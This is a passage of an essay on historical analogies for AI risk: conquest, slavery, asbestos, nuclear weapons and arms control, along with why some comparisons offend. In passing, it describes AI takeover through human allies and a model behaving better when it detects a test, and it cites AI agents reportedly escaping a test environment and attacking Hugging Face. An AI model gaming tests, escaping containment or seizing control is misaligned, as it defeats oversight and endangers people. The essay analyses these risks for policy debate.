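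The claim that slightly better technology and cunning are enough for conquest has much weaker support. In Mexico and Peru the invaders had large military advantages over societies weakened by disease and division, and Narváez failed with similar advantages where he had no such weakness to exploit. Albuquerque is Kokotajlo's best example of success without disease, but he conquered ports with the help of superior ships. The Spaniards did win while fighting among themselves, as Kokotajlo claims, but he can't fully explain why, so it is hard to know whether AI systems could too.

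The scenario in which AI wins through human allies has the best historical support. It requires people who are divided enough to use a powerful newcomer against their rivals and who can't remove it after the fighting. The first condition is common in history and easy to imagine today. In Mexico, the second depended on epidemics, continuing support from Spain and a misunderstanding about how Spain would rule, so anyone who applies the case to AI has to explain what would replace these factors.

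## Why do some historical comparisons offend people or strike them as strange?

Some speakers use the conquest of Mexico to explain what AI could do, and their listeners may include descendants of people who were killed or enslaved in it. Some listeners find the comparison offensive, and others just find it odd. Those who are offended may object that the speaker is using a real atrocity to illustrate a harm that might never happen, implying that the conquered were less intelligent, treating living peoples as extinct or passive, or voicing a fear of colonisation while ignoring the people who went through it. A comparison can deserve one of these objections without deserving the others.

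The evidence that takeover analogies offend people is anecdotal. It consists mainly of forum exchanges, which can't show how many readers objected or stopped listening. The best-known critiques of AI's links with colonialism apply to these analogies only indirectly, because none is about using conquests as precedents for AI takeover. *The Whiteness of AI*, by Cave and Dihal, examines pictures of robots and films about them. *Decolonial AI*, by Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), is mostly concerned with systems already in use, such as software that helps courts and hospitals make decisions. *Making Kin with the Machines*, by Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018), draws on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to ask how people should treat machines. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), does discuss the fear of superintelligence, but traces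 it to capitalism.

### Using atrocities as illustrations

Miller describes the Nazi camps as a lower bound on how bad the future could be, which invites the first complaint, that murdered people have become a device in someone else's argument. Similar comparisons outside AI have caused offence. In 2003 the animal-rights group PETA exhibited photographs of concentration-camp prisoners beside photographs of farm animals. The Anti-Defamation League condemned the exhibition, and PETA's president apologised two years later for the pain it had caused. The exhibition offended people even though PETA had meant to raise concern for animals, not to belittle the prisoners. Comparisons with AI takeover involve human victims, but they still set imaginary victims beside real ones.

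The usual reply is that describing a crime is not endorsing it. Kokotajlo, for example, says he doesn't mean it as praise when he calls the conquistadors "successful". This answers anyone who suspects him of admiring Cortés, but not someone who objects to using the dead as evidence. A better reply to that person is that people often study past atrocities to prevent future ones, and few object. The important question is whether the argument depends on the atrocity. Kokotajlo needs a conquest of some kind, because he claims that small groups can take control of large societies. Miller hardly needs the camps, because sceptics generally accept that a future could be terrible but doubt that AI would make it so.

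Some writers who use colonial history endorse colonisation as well as describe it. One forum post used the colonisation of North America to think about taking part in AI development, and concluded that anyone who would have stopped it all on seeing the horrors would have been on the wrong side of history. A commenter objected that the post was persuasive in large part because its example had turned out well, and that early Soviet communism had equally high ideals and ended in disaster. The commenter accepted only for the sake of argument that colonisation had turned out well. Many Indigenous people would reject that claim, and they would be objecting to an endorsement the author actually made.

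### Did the more intelligent side win?

Some people say a superintelligence would be to us as Europeans were to the Aztecs. If this means that the Europeans were more intelligent, it repeats an old justification for empire. As Cave and Dihal recount, Europeans claimed that some races had greater mental ability than others, and judged those they ranked lower unfit to rule themselves or their lands. This made conquest seem legitimate, or even a duty. Better weapons and ships made conquest possible, and Europeans also took them as proof that they were an advanced civilisation with a right to rule.

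The comparison is also bad history. The Spaniards' advantages, such as steel, immunity to smallpox and local allies, don't show that they were cleverer than the people they fought. Kokotajlo avoids this mistake by attributing their cunning to experience. But if the two sides were equally intelligent, the conquest can't show that the more intelligent side wins. Listeners who object to the racial implication have therefore also found a gap in the argument, because applying the comparison to AI requires a separate argument that intelligence would give a machine advantages like those the Spaniards had.

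Cave and Dihal also argue that White audiences of takeover stories imagine being surpassed by superior versions of themselves, and that this is why Arnold Schwarzenegger plays the Terminator. Dihal says in a University of Cambridge press release that White culture "can't imagine being taken over" by beings resembling races it has called inferior. If so, a European conqueror may seem a natural analogy for AI partly because the people choosing the analogy belong to that culture.

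Cave and Dihal's evidence is suggestive but limited. It includes two Google image searches from April 2020 and a selection of well-known films, and they describe their method as qualitative. One of their examples fits the claim poorly. Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, is an alien emperor with stereotypically East Asian features, so White audiences could evidently imagine a threat from a people many of them regarded as inferior. Cave and Dihal might reply that Ming is wicked rather than superior.

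Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, asks researchers to consider gender together with race and to notice the different ways creators portray whiteness. Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) is much more hostile and replies that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic. That is a fair description of the technology, but Cave and Dihal were writing about how people picture it.

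### Living peoples

A speaker who warns that humanity could "go the way of the Aztecs" is usually thinking of the end of a state, but listeners may reasonably hear a claim that the people vanished. More than 1.6 million people in Mexico still speak Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs and many of their enemies, and millions in the Andes speak Quechua, the main language of the Inca empire.

In *The War of the Worlds* (1898), H. G. Wells asks readers not to judge his Martian invaders too harshly, because Europeans had waged a war of extermination in Tasmania. Critics of colonial comparisons might approve of this one, because it makes British readers imagine themselves as the colonised and reminds them who the colonisers were. But Wells also made the mistake of writing that the Tasmanians had been "entirely swept out of existence". Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, and for much of the time since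 then they have had to insist that they exist.

People who object to a conquest analogy can also make the conquered seem passive. In one recent exchange, a commenter said that criticising fear-based approaches to AI was like telling Native Americans that their fear of European settlers was the problem. The author replied that this comparison made humanity look doomed, when people are still building AI and can steer it. That is a good reason to doubt the analogy, but the author also said that Native peoples could have done nothing to change an outcome that was "never up to" them. The Tlaxcalans and the Māori chiefs who signed the Treaty of Waitangi did change what happened to their peoples, although not as much as they hoped.

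Mohamed and colleagues emphasise that colonialism "was never only an act of imposition". Colonised peoples organised, rebelled and changed opinion in the countries that ruled them. A history that includes this is more accurate, and it is also more useful to people worried about AI, because a story in which the weaker side does nothing can't show what resistance achieves. Writers can overcorrect, though, since a lecture on Moctezuma's errors can sound as if it blames him for the conquest. Mohamed and colleagues also warn against "speaking for the oppressed", which a writer on AI does by announcing what the Aztecs would have wanted us to learn from their defeat.

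### Whose fear gets attention?

Archer Pechawis, a Plains Cree artist who co-wrote *Making Kin with the Machines*, fears "anonymous hyper-intelligences" working for governments and corporations, not a rogue superintelligence "going Skynet". He worries that they would have the values that led to the genocide of Indigenous peoples and even less public accountability than their makers. Like people who fear misaligned AI, he expects extremely powerful systems, but in his scenario the systems do what their owners want.

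Some of the peoples who appear in essays on AI takeover have already experienced systems like these on a smaller scale. Mohamed and colleagues report, for example, that Māori were the first targets of a predictive system for child welfare in New Zealand. They also describe how Cambridge Analytica tested its election tools in Kenya and Nigeria, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. They call the safety of advanced AI a critical issue, but object that an influential set of AI principles, agreed at Asilomar in California in 2017, didn't address whose values the systems would represent or who would bear the risks first.

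These critics also connect AI with colonial history, but they mostly claim that colonial inequalities have continued, whereas people who use conquest as a precedent claim only that something similar could happen. If a company tests risky software in a former colony because the law there is weak, old inequalities are part of the cause. No such causal link connects Cortés with a future AI system. The complaint about selective attention therefore justifies discussing present harms too, but it doesn't show that the takeover analogy is false.

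Chiang instead accuses rich people in the technology industry of seeing their own ruthlessness in machines. The blog post *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) reproduces his opening example, Elon Musk's story of an AI given the apparently harmless job of picking strawberries. Chiang thinks a machine that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences behaves like a company with no restraints. Salon (2017) quotes his conclusion that Silicon Valley capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Lewis and colleagues similarly see "striking parallels" between people who expect computers to master the messiness of the world and the people who colonised North America and the Pacific.

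In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) replies that such resemblances are easy to find and prove nothing about the risk. He jokes that physicists might have invented black holes because star scientists suck up university funding. He adds that the fear didn't begin in Silicon Valley, since Bostrom at Oxford and Yudkowsky had developed the argument before technology billionaires took it up. Alexander is right that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Several of his readers thought he had misread Chiang, and that Chiang's real subject was the danger of capitalism. On their reading, the comparison gives people a reason to worry about both dangers, because a company that pursues only profit may be the one that builds the superintelligence.

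### Telling the same story better

Speakers can avoid much of this offence. Suppose someone says, "The Aztecs were a primitive people who took the Spaniards for gods. The smarter side won and the Aztecs disappeared. When superintelligence arrives, we'll be the Aztecs." Almost every factual claim here is false, and the argument depends on the least defensible one, that the Spaniards won because they were smarter.

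The speaker could say instead, "Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men. Most of the soldiers who took the Aztec capital two years later came from Tlaxcala and other Indigenous states, which had their own reasons to fight. Smallpox had also weakened the city. The Tlaxcalans bargained hard and kept some self-government, but they hadn't expected Spain to rule the whole country. A government that relies on an AI system to beat a rival could misjudge that system in the same way, and might have less to bargain with."

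The second version keeps the argument that a society can lose control to a newcomer it doesn't understand, but drops the claim that greater intelligence guarantees victory, which the conquest doesn't support. It takes longer to say, which is a disadvantage in an interview, and it won't satisfy someone who thinks the subject is too painful to use at all. A speaker can often choose another case for such listeners.

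| Claim about AI | Another example | What the example lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A small force can take over a large society | Roughly 7,000 men invaded England with William of Normandy in 1066, and within 20 years Normans and their allies had replaced most of the great landowners | A newcomer who starts with little, since William already ruled a duchy |
| An ally can become a ruler | In 1644 the Chinese general Wu Sangui let a Manchu army through the Great Wall to help him fight rebels, and the Manchus ruled China until 1912 | A small newcomer, since the Manchus already had a state and a large army |
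| A more capable species can endanger a weaker one without hating it | Humans and chimpanzees | Negotiation, alliances and politics |

Comparisons to the Norman conquest of England and the Manchu conquest of China are less likely to offend, mostly because these conquests happened long ago and aren't tied to a racial theory that people still use. Few English people still resent the Normans, and nobody thinks the English lost because they were less intelligent. This is true even though William's army devastated northern England and Manchu troops massacred the people of Yangzhou in 1645.

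Carlsmith likes to compare advanced AI to a second species. When he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, he often says that advanced AI would be like a second species more powerful than humans, and that this is scary, though he calls the logic "very far from airtight". The comparison avoids ranking one human society above another, but it gives the listener very little to check.

### AI systems as slaves

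Some comparisons reverse the roles and make humans the oppressors. Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour, in *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play in which manufactured workers rise up and kill almost everyone. Cave and Dihal say *Blade Runner* also follows the pattern of a slave rebellion, although White actors play the rebels.

A speaker who warns about AI takeover by comparing it to a slave revolt puts the audience in the position of slaveholders and makes the slaves' freedom the disaster. The comparison seems apt because slaveholders depended on people whom they controlled only by force. In Haiti, enslaved people rose in 1791 and had driven out the French by 1804. A listener who thinks the Haitians were right may conclude that an AI revolt would be right too, or that the comparison fails because software isn't a person.

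People also use the comparison with slavery to argue about how we should treat machines. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that robots are property and people owe them nothing. She later regretted the word "slaves", because she had meant servants that nobody could wrong, and readers naturally thought of human slavery. Lewis and colleagues take the opposite view. They write that Indigenous people know what it is like when scientists and preachers declare them non-human, and that treating the human-like as slaves degrades every relationship it touches, including the master's.

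The Lakota artist Suzanne Kite goes further in their essay, saying that no entity is safe from enslavement under a way of thinking that can enslave "even a single object". Carlsmith, by contrast, wants an account of why someone may own a laptop but not a slave, and thinks any such account must point to differences between the two. Kite thinks it is a mistake even to ask which beings qualify for respect. Indigenous people also disagree with one another about this. When Pechawis suggested at a dinner in 2018 that AI systems could become kin, most of his guests, mainly Native people from several nations, opposed the idea, some vehemently.

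One objection to the slavery comparison is that slaveholders overrode enslaved people's wishes, whereas developers can train an AI system to want to serve. If the system has no experiences, there may be nobody to wrong. But training a system that has experiences to enjoy servitude isn't obviously better, since a slaveholder who could have altered people's minds to make them welcome slavery would have committed a further wrong by doing so. We therefore can't use the comparison to settle what we owe machines until we know more about whether they have experiences.

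### Fear of AI as prejudice

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson asks why people are so willing to "other" AIs, or treat them as an alien and threatening group. He thinks the reason is partly prejudice against the idea of a metal mind and partly a fear of change made worse by ignorance of what future AI will be like.

According to Carlsmith, Hanson argues that worried people fear future AIs more than future humans for two reasons. They think AIs are more likely than future humans to kill people, overthrow governments and take property, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks they are wrong on both counts. He expects developers to design AIs to fit into human roles, and laws to restrain AIs as they restrain people. He also expects human values to keep changing, even without AI, until our descendants seem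 alien to us. If he is right, people fear AIs more only because they are partial to their own group.

Carlsmith replies that some differences do justify fear. If Bob likes murder and is about to gain power, people are right to try to stop him, and tolerance has never required them to let him proceed. An AI trained to be useful in the economy may still have values unlike ours, and laws may not restrain AIs that hold most of the physical power. He concedes that people have often mistaken those who were merely different for murderers. He also shares Hanson's discomfort with trying to control what future beings will value.

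Racists were wrong about the people they feared, so comparing fear of AI to racism works only if that fear is also wrong, which is what the two sides dispute. Calling the fear prejudice assumes the answer. The comparison may also offend people who have suffered racism, since it likens them to machines that might really be dangerous. It is more useful as a warning to check each fear against evidence.

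One of Carlsmith's readers found a stronger point in Hanson, which is that prejudiced people often imagine an outgroup as a single bloc, and many takeover stories likewise assume that AIs will unite against humans. The reader observed that clever people could in principle defeat everyone else, but they don't see themselves as a group and have no common cause. Another reader answered that if few of the AIs are safe, humans might be no better off if the AIs fight one another. The dispute is then about how AIs would cooperate, which researchers can study directly.

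Some evidence also suggests that seeing machines as outsiders makes people kinder to one another. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced* reports six studies with 3,312 participants in total. Reminding people of robot workers reduced their prejudice towards other human groups and led them to set more equal wages in a simulated economy, apparently because they thought more about what humans have in common. The researchers acknowledge that automation sometimes worsens tensions between groups. The studies concerned jobs, so they don't show whether fear of an AI takeover would have the same effect.

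### Strangeness and "weirdness points"

A comparison can seem odd without offending anyone. Many people would wonder why a speaker had brought up the Border Gateway Protocol, though few would object to it on moral grounds. In a 2014 LessWrong post, Peter Hurford argued that each person has a limited number of "weirdness points" and should spend them carefully. Someone who urges friends to give away half their income, become vegan, have their bodies frozen and support open borders will meet a lot of resistance, and would do better to pick one.

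The idea derives from the work of the psychologist Edwin Hollander, who proposed in 1958 that people earn "idiosyncrasy credit" in a group by being competent and following its norms, and can then depart from those norms without losing their standing. In an experiment published in 1960, he placed in groups of engineering students a confederate who was usually right about the task. The confederate had more influence when he or she followed the group's procedures at first and broke them later than when he or she broke them from the start.

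A person's credit, in Hollander's sense, depends on what a particular group thinks of them. A respected general can tell other officers that software might seize power without losing much standing, while a stranger on the internet has no credit to begin with. Speakers can earn more credit, although the term "weirdness points" suggests a fixed supply. People with little credit can also spread unpopular views. In a 1969 experiment by Serge Moscovici and his colleagues, two confederates in a group of six consistently called blue slides green. About 8% of the other participants' answers were "green", compared with less than 1% in groups without confederates. Most of these participants never called a slide green, but speakers who keep repeating a strange claim may persuade a few people.

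A historical example can make a claim about AI seem less strange by showing that something similar has happened. The idea that a machine could end up governing us sounds less like a film plot when compared to a trading company that ended up governing much of India. But an example can also make the argument seem stranger. A listener who came to hear about chatbots also has to follow an account of a sixteenth-century war, and may suspect that the speaker had no better argument. If the speaker gets the war wrong, anyone who knows the history will trust them less about AI too. Finance officials who remember 2008 will probably find a story about bank rescues less strange than one about Cortés.

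## What can earlier dangerous technologies teach about AI?

Most of the historical comparisons that policymakers make for AI are with earlier technologies. Toxicologists have tested a similar comparison, between carbon nanotubes and asbestos, in the laboratory. Carbon nanotubes are tiny cylinders of carbon that manufacturers use to strengthen plastics and improve batteries. Many are long, thin and durable, like the fibres of asbestos, a mineral that builders used for insulation through much of the twentieth century and that has killed many of the people who worked with it.

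### Asbestos and carbon nanotubes

Asbestos is harmful largely because of the shape of its fibres. Thin fibres can travel deep into the lungs. Immune cells try to engulf them, but a cell can't close around a fibre much longer than itself, and its failed attempts inflame the surrounding tissue. The fibres hardly dissolve, so the inflammation can last for years. Some fibres reach the lining of the chest, where they can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades later. Jaurand, Renier and Daubriac (2009), in *Mesothelioma*, acknowledged that nobody fully understood this process, but thought toxicologists knew enough to form hypotheses about nanotubes, such as that long ones would be dangerous and short ones much less so, although both consist of carbon.

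Craig Poland and colleagues had tested this in 2008. They injected the abdomens of mice with 50 micrograms of long nanotubes, short or tangled nanotubes, long or short asbestos fibres, or roughly round particles of carbon. They chose the abdomen because its lining resembles that of the chest and is easier to reach. Within a week, the long nanotubes caused inflammation and clumps of immune cells, much as the long asbestos fibres did, while the short nanotubes caused little of either.

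The mice had not inhaled the nanotubes, so the experiment couldn't show how many would reach the chest lining of a factory worker. It also ended long before a tumour could have grown. *Toxicology of Nanomaterials* points out that the experiment did not establish whether the inflammation would persist and lead to cancer.

Later experiments addressed that question. *Dose-dependent mesothelioma induction by intraperitoneal administration of multi-wall carbon nanotubes* (Takagi, Hirose and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which groups of 20 cancer-prone mice received a single injection of 300, 30 or 3 micrograms of nanotubes, and 19, 17 and 5 of them, respectively, developed mesothelioma. Another team found no mesothelioma in rats after two years, even at high doses, but as *Toxicology of Nanomaterials* notes, those nanotubes were less than a thousandth of a millimetre long, and Poland's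 result implied that such short ones would do little harm. *The carcinogenic effect of various multi-walled carbon nanotubes (MWCNTs) after intraperitoneal injection* (Rittinghausen, Hackbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes a study of 500 rats in which all four kinds of nanotube tested caused mesothelioma. The straightest kinds did so soonest and most often.

The comparison fits some nanotubes better than others. According to Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Nanotubes*, the evidence of cancer in animals comes especially from one type, MWCNT-7. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed MWCNT-7 as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the rest. Barbarino and Giordano (2021) review this decision in *Assessment of the Carcinogenicity of Carbon Nanotubes in the Respiratory System*. Nobody has yet shown that nanotubes cause cancer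 in people, but this is only mildly reassuring because mesothelioma takes so long to develop.

The asbestos analogy was useful because toxicologists already knew roughly which features caused the damage, and could vary one of them and see the effect within days. No such experiment is possible for an AI takeover, but smaller claims about AI are easier to test. For example, Volkswagen's software reduced its cars' emissions when it detected a test, which suggests that an AI model might also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Researchers can give a model the same task with and without signs of a test, and compare the results.

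### Genetically modified crops

People also compared nanotechnology to genetically modified (GM) crops. In the late 1990s many European shoppers turned against GM food, supermarkets removed it from their own-brand products, and the European Union stopped approving new crops for several years. Promoters of nanotechnology feared that the public would reject it too. This analogy was about public opinion, so researchers couldn't test it with experiments on mice.

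The philosopher Ronald Sandler and the political scientist W. D. Kay criticised the analogy between GM food and nanotechnology in 2006. They argued, with good reason, that it exaggerated the likelihood of a backlash. People ate GM food and it offered shoppers little obvious benefit, whereas nanotechnology was used in sunscreens, coatings and electronics. Sandler and Kay also thought the analogy misled people about why the public should be consulted. If the aim is to avoid another GM backlash, consultation becomes a way of winning acceptance, and officials may forget that the public's objections could be correct.

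No revolt on that scale followed. But governments had paid for public discussion of nanotechnology partly because they feared one, so it is hard to know whether the analogy was wrong or the precautions worked. Poland's team could compare long nanotubes with short ones, but no one could observe what would have happened in Europe if officials had ignored the warning.

Claudia Schwarz-Plaschg, who studies science and society, argued in 2018 that analogies stimulate and restrict what people imagine about a new technology, and that people use them to justify policies and funding. An official who compares a new material to asbestos will ask whether its particles are safe and may pay for toxicology. One who compares it to GM crops will ask whether the public will accept it and may pay for focus groups. An AI company could likewise focus on safety or public acceptance without noticing that it had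 made a choice, depending on whether it fears becoming the next asbestos industry or the next Monsanto.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

The best-known nuclear story in debates about AI is about an expert who was wrong. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times*. Szilard later said he thought of the nuclear chain reaction while waiting to cross a London street. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who often tells this story, has said the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than a day.

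The first part of the story is well documented, but "essentially solved" is an exaggeration. Szilard had realised that if an element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the number of reactions would double at each step. The eightieth step would involve about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. But he didn't know of any element that behaved this way. He suspected beryllium and later tried indium, but neither worked. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered the fission of uranium only in December 1938, and a team in Chicago ran the first reactor four years later. Almost twelve years passed between Rutherford's speech and the bombing of Hiroshima.

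Rutherford was also closer to right than the story implies. He was discussing experiments in which physicists fired charged particles at atoms. Nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford's private view differed from his public one, and that he had quietly advised a senior British defence official to keep an eye on the subject.

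Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy shows that a leading expert can publicly reject a technology that arrives within a decade or so. He seems to have gone wrong because his objections, though sound, covered only the methods he knew of, and the danger came from one he hadn't considered. When an AI researcher calls superintelligence impossible, people can ask whether the researcher's reasons rule out every route to it or only today's methods.

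The story can't show that such a researcher is wrong, or even likely to be. People remember Rutherford's remark because it turned out to be so wrong. Most physicists also dismissed cold fusion in 1989, and they were right. Experts have been too optimistic as well. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion power within two decades.

In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction in uranium. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said about ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Leo Szilard, who told this story, thought Fermi's idea of caution was to play down the possibility, while his own was to assume the chain reaction would happen and prepare for it. Fermi and Szilard disagreed less about physics than about how to respond to a probability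 of that size, as many people now do about AI.

### What did Szilard's example teach?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilard and recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff, according to a 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* that Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* summarises in Russian. But Szilard gave different advice at different times, so his life offers precedents for secrecy, racing and restraint. In early 1939 he asked physicists to keep their results secret. That summer he drafted the letter, signed by Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to support research on uranium. In 1945 he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender.

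American secrecy about graphite may not have slowed German nuclear research, which weakens it as a precedent for AI laboratories publishing less. According to a popular account, American physicists withheld the finding that pure graphite works well in a reactor, so the Germans relied on a mistaken measurement, chose scarce heavy water and fell behind. But the historian Mark Walker, who used German records, found that another physicist had told the German army that impurities had spoiled the measurement. The army preferred heavy water mainly because of the cost of sufficiently pure graphite.

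The precedent for racing to build advanced AI is Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, which warned that Germany might be building an atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026) reports in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and that the American energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb, and Gibbons notes that Einstein came to see signing the letter as his biggest regret.

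That is a good reason to check how close a rival is, but it doesn't show that the United States is wrong about China now. American scientists in the 1940s could learn very little about the German programme, whereas anyone can use and test the models that Chinese companies release. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If he is right, the race is more real than the one Szilard feared, and it would be harder to arrange a slowdown.

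### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

The case for governing AI the way states govern nuclear weapons depends on the two technologies sharing the features that make control possible.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large industrial plants to produce | Advanced chips, which only a few companies can make |
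| Detectability | Satellites can count missile silos, and seismometers pick up most tests | Satellites can find a large data centre but can't see what it is computing |
| Copying | Every new warhead needs its own fissile material | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy the file |
| Civilian value | Reactors produce electricity, but a warhead has no peaceful use in practice | The same model can help a biologist, write software or attack a network |
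| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly private companies |

The comparison with nuclear weapons is closest before a company trains a model. Training the most capable systems takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and a government can restrict their sale much as it restricts equipment for enriching uranium. Once the model exists, the resemblance largely disappears, because a thief who steals its weights can run as many copies as the available computers allow, while a stolen warhead can't be copied. Controls on AI can also block valuable civilian uses, since a rule that keeps a capable model away from criminals may keep it away from hospitals too.

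The *Foreign Affairs* article makes several of these points and adds that people who cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model tend to assume that nuclear governance has succeeded, although scholars still dispute how much it achieved. The article also notes that the bombing of Japan turned fear into political action, and that AI has had no comparable event. If states agree to strict controls only after a catastrophe, the nuclear precedent is discouraging for anyone who wants controls on AI before one.

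Gibbons compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can decide more or less alone to release a model that others might use to harm millions. But voters elect presidents, Congress can impeach them, and officers can refuse their unlawful orders, whereas company executives answer mainly to investors. Gibbons uses the comparison to argue for regulation, and it works well because her argument depends on the differences as much as on the similarity.

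Gibbons also considers "surety", the American military's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. Armies guard warheads and build in devices to prevent unauthorised use, while AI companies make money by distributing their products as widely as they can. She cites the AI agents that left OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face as evidence that surety will be harder to achieve for AI. A warhead goes missing only if a person takes or loses it, so guards and locks designed for warheads don't deal with a system that can search for a way out.

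### Encryption, the internet and genetic engineering

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), by Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines four precedents: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. For each, Vermeer considers how far people agreed on norms, what physical or other assets there were to control, and how governments worked with the private sector. Which precedent is most useful depends on what AI turns out to be like. Nuclear governance is relevant if AI could cause very widespread harm and depends on assets that states can control. The light regulation of the internet is a more natural model if the risks are small.

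Encryption is probably the closest precedent for a model's weights, because it is also software. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. His supporters later published its source code as a book, since the export rules didn't cover printed text. The government had given up most of its restrictions by 2000. Governments will have the same difficulty stopping copies of an openly released AI model from spreading. But PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, while the largest AI models need expensive hardware, which governments could still control after the weights are public.

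Genetic engineering is a more hopeful case. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health then made similar rules a condition of its grants. The field was small, most of its researchers depended on public money, and few companies had invested in it yet. AI has none of these advantages. The pause is good evidence that scientists can stop voluntarily, but only weak evidence that companies will do so when hundreds of billions of dollars are at stake.

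One forum writer examined seven popular analogies for AI (aliens, the brain, climate change, electricity, the industrial revolution, the neocortex and nuclear fission) and concluded that no precedent closely matches AI across the fifty or more features that matter for governing it. The writer warned that people who rely on one analogy become overconfident and miss things. Someone who thinks only of nuclear weapons will look for a scarce material to guard. If they also consider climate change, they will notice that each country benefits when others hold back, and so has a reason not to hold back itself. But climate change takes decades and AI may change within months, so the climate analogy would mislead anyone estimating how much time there is to negotiate.

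Using several analogies helps most when people choose a different one for each question, though it doesn't make a bad analogy any better. For example, they might use encryption to think about how models spread and uranium to think about how states might ration chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal to deter a race to superintelligence by threatening sabotage, relies on the nuclear comparison more heavily than most. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected a great power to begin with covert cyberattacks on a rival's project and, if necessary, to bomb its data centres. They thought the great powers already deterred one another in roughly this way, and wanted them to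 make the arrangement more stable, partly by keeping data centres away from cities.

Nuclear deterrence works through retaliation. A state that wants to avoid nuclear war can wait, because its submarines would survive an attack and could strike back. Under the AI proposal, waiting is dangerous because a rival that finishes its superintelligence may be impossible to retaliate against. Each side therefore has to attack before its rival finishes, relying on its spies' beliefs about the project.

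The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem. Spies might miss a breakthrough that needs no unusual amount of computing until it is too late to act, or they might mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and cause a needless war. The forecaster Peter Wildeford also doubted that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough, or sabotage it reliably enough, for the threat to work. Supporters can answer that deterrence has never required certainty, and that a government planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a data centre will hesitate if there is a fair chance of losing it. This answer is plausible as long as progress depends on a few very large data centres.

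Attacks on unfinished nuclear programmes are a closer precedent for attacks on AI projects than the Cold War stand-off is. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and some historians think this persuaded Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret programme. The Stuxnet worm wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. These attacks at most delayed the programmes, and the prospect of further attacks did not persuade either country to stop. If a state moved an AI project underground or dispersed it after an attack, the project would also be harder to monitor.

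### Arms control and the pace of AI

Other people hope that states can agree to limit AI, and they look to Cold War treaties. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company pointed to arms-control agreements but gave few specifics.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate the pace of AI development, and that democracies then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors.

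He found a precedent for the evaluators in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The precedent is mixed. Access lets an evaluator discover a danger, but someone still needs the power and the will to stop it. American supervisors worked inside several of the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its own supervisors had found problems but had not acted forcefully enough.

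According to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei took the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) as his model for an international speed limit on AI self-improvement. The article objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It notes that the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but not underground.

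This is a serious objection, but it applies only to monitoring from outside. In 1963 the two sides also discussed inspections on each other's territory, but couldn't agree on how many to allow. By 1987 they were more willing. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. Evaluators inside AI companies could do similar work, but they would need to see much more than the inspectors at Votkinsk, who checked what left the factory. Someone measuring self-improvement would need to know how a company trains its models, and could leave with valuable secrets.

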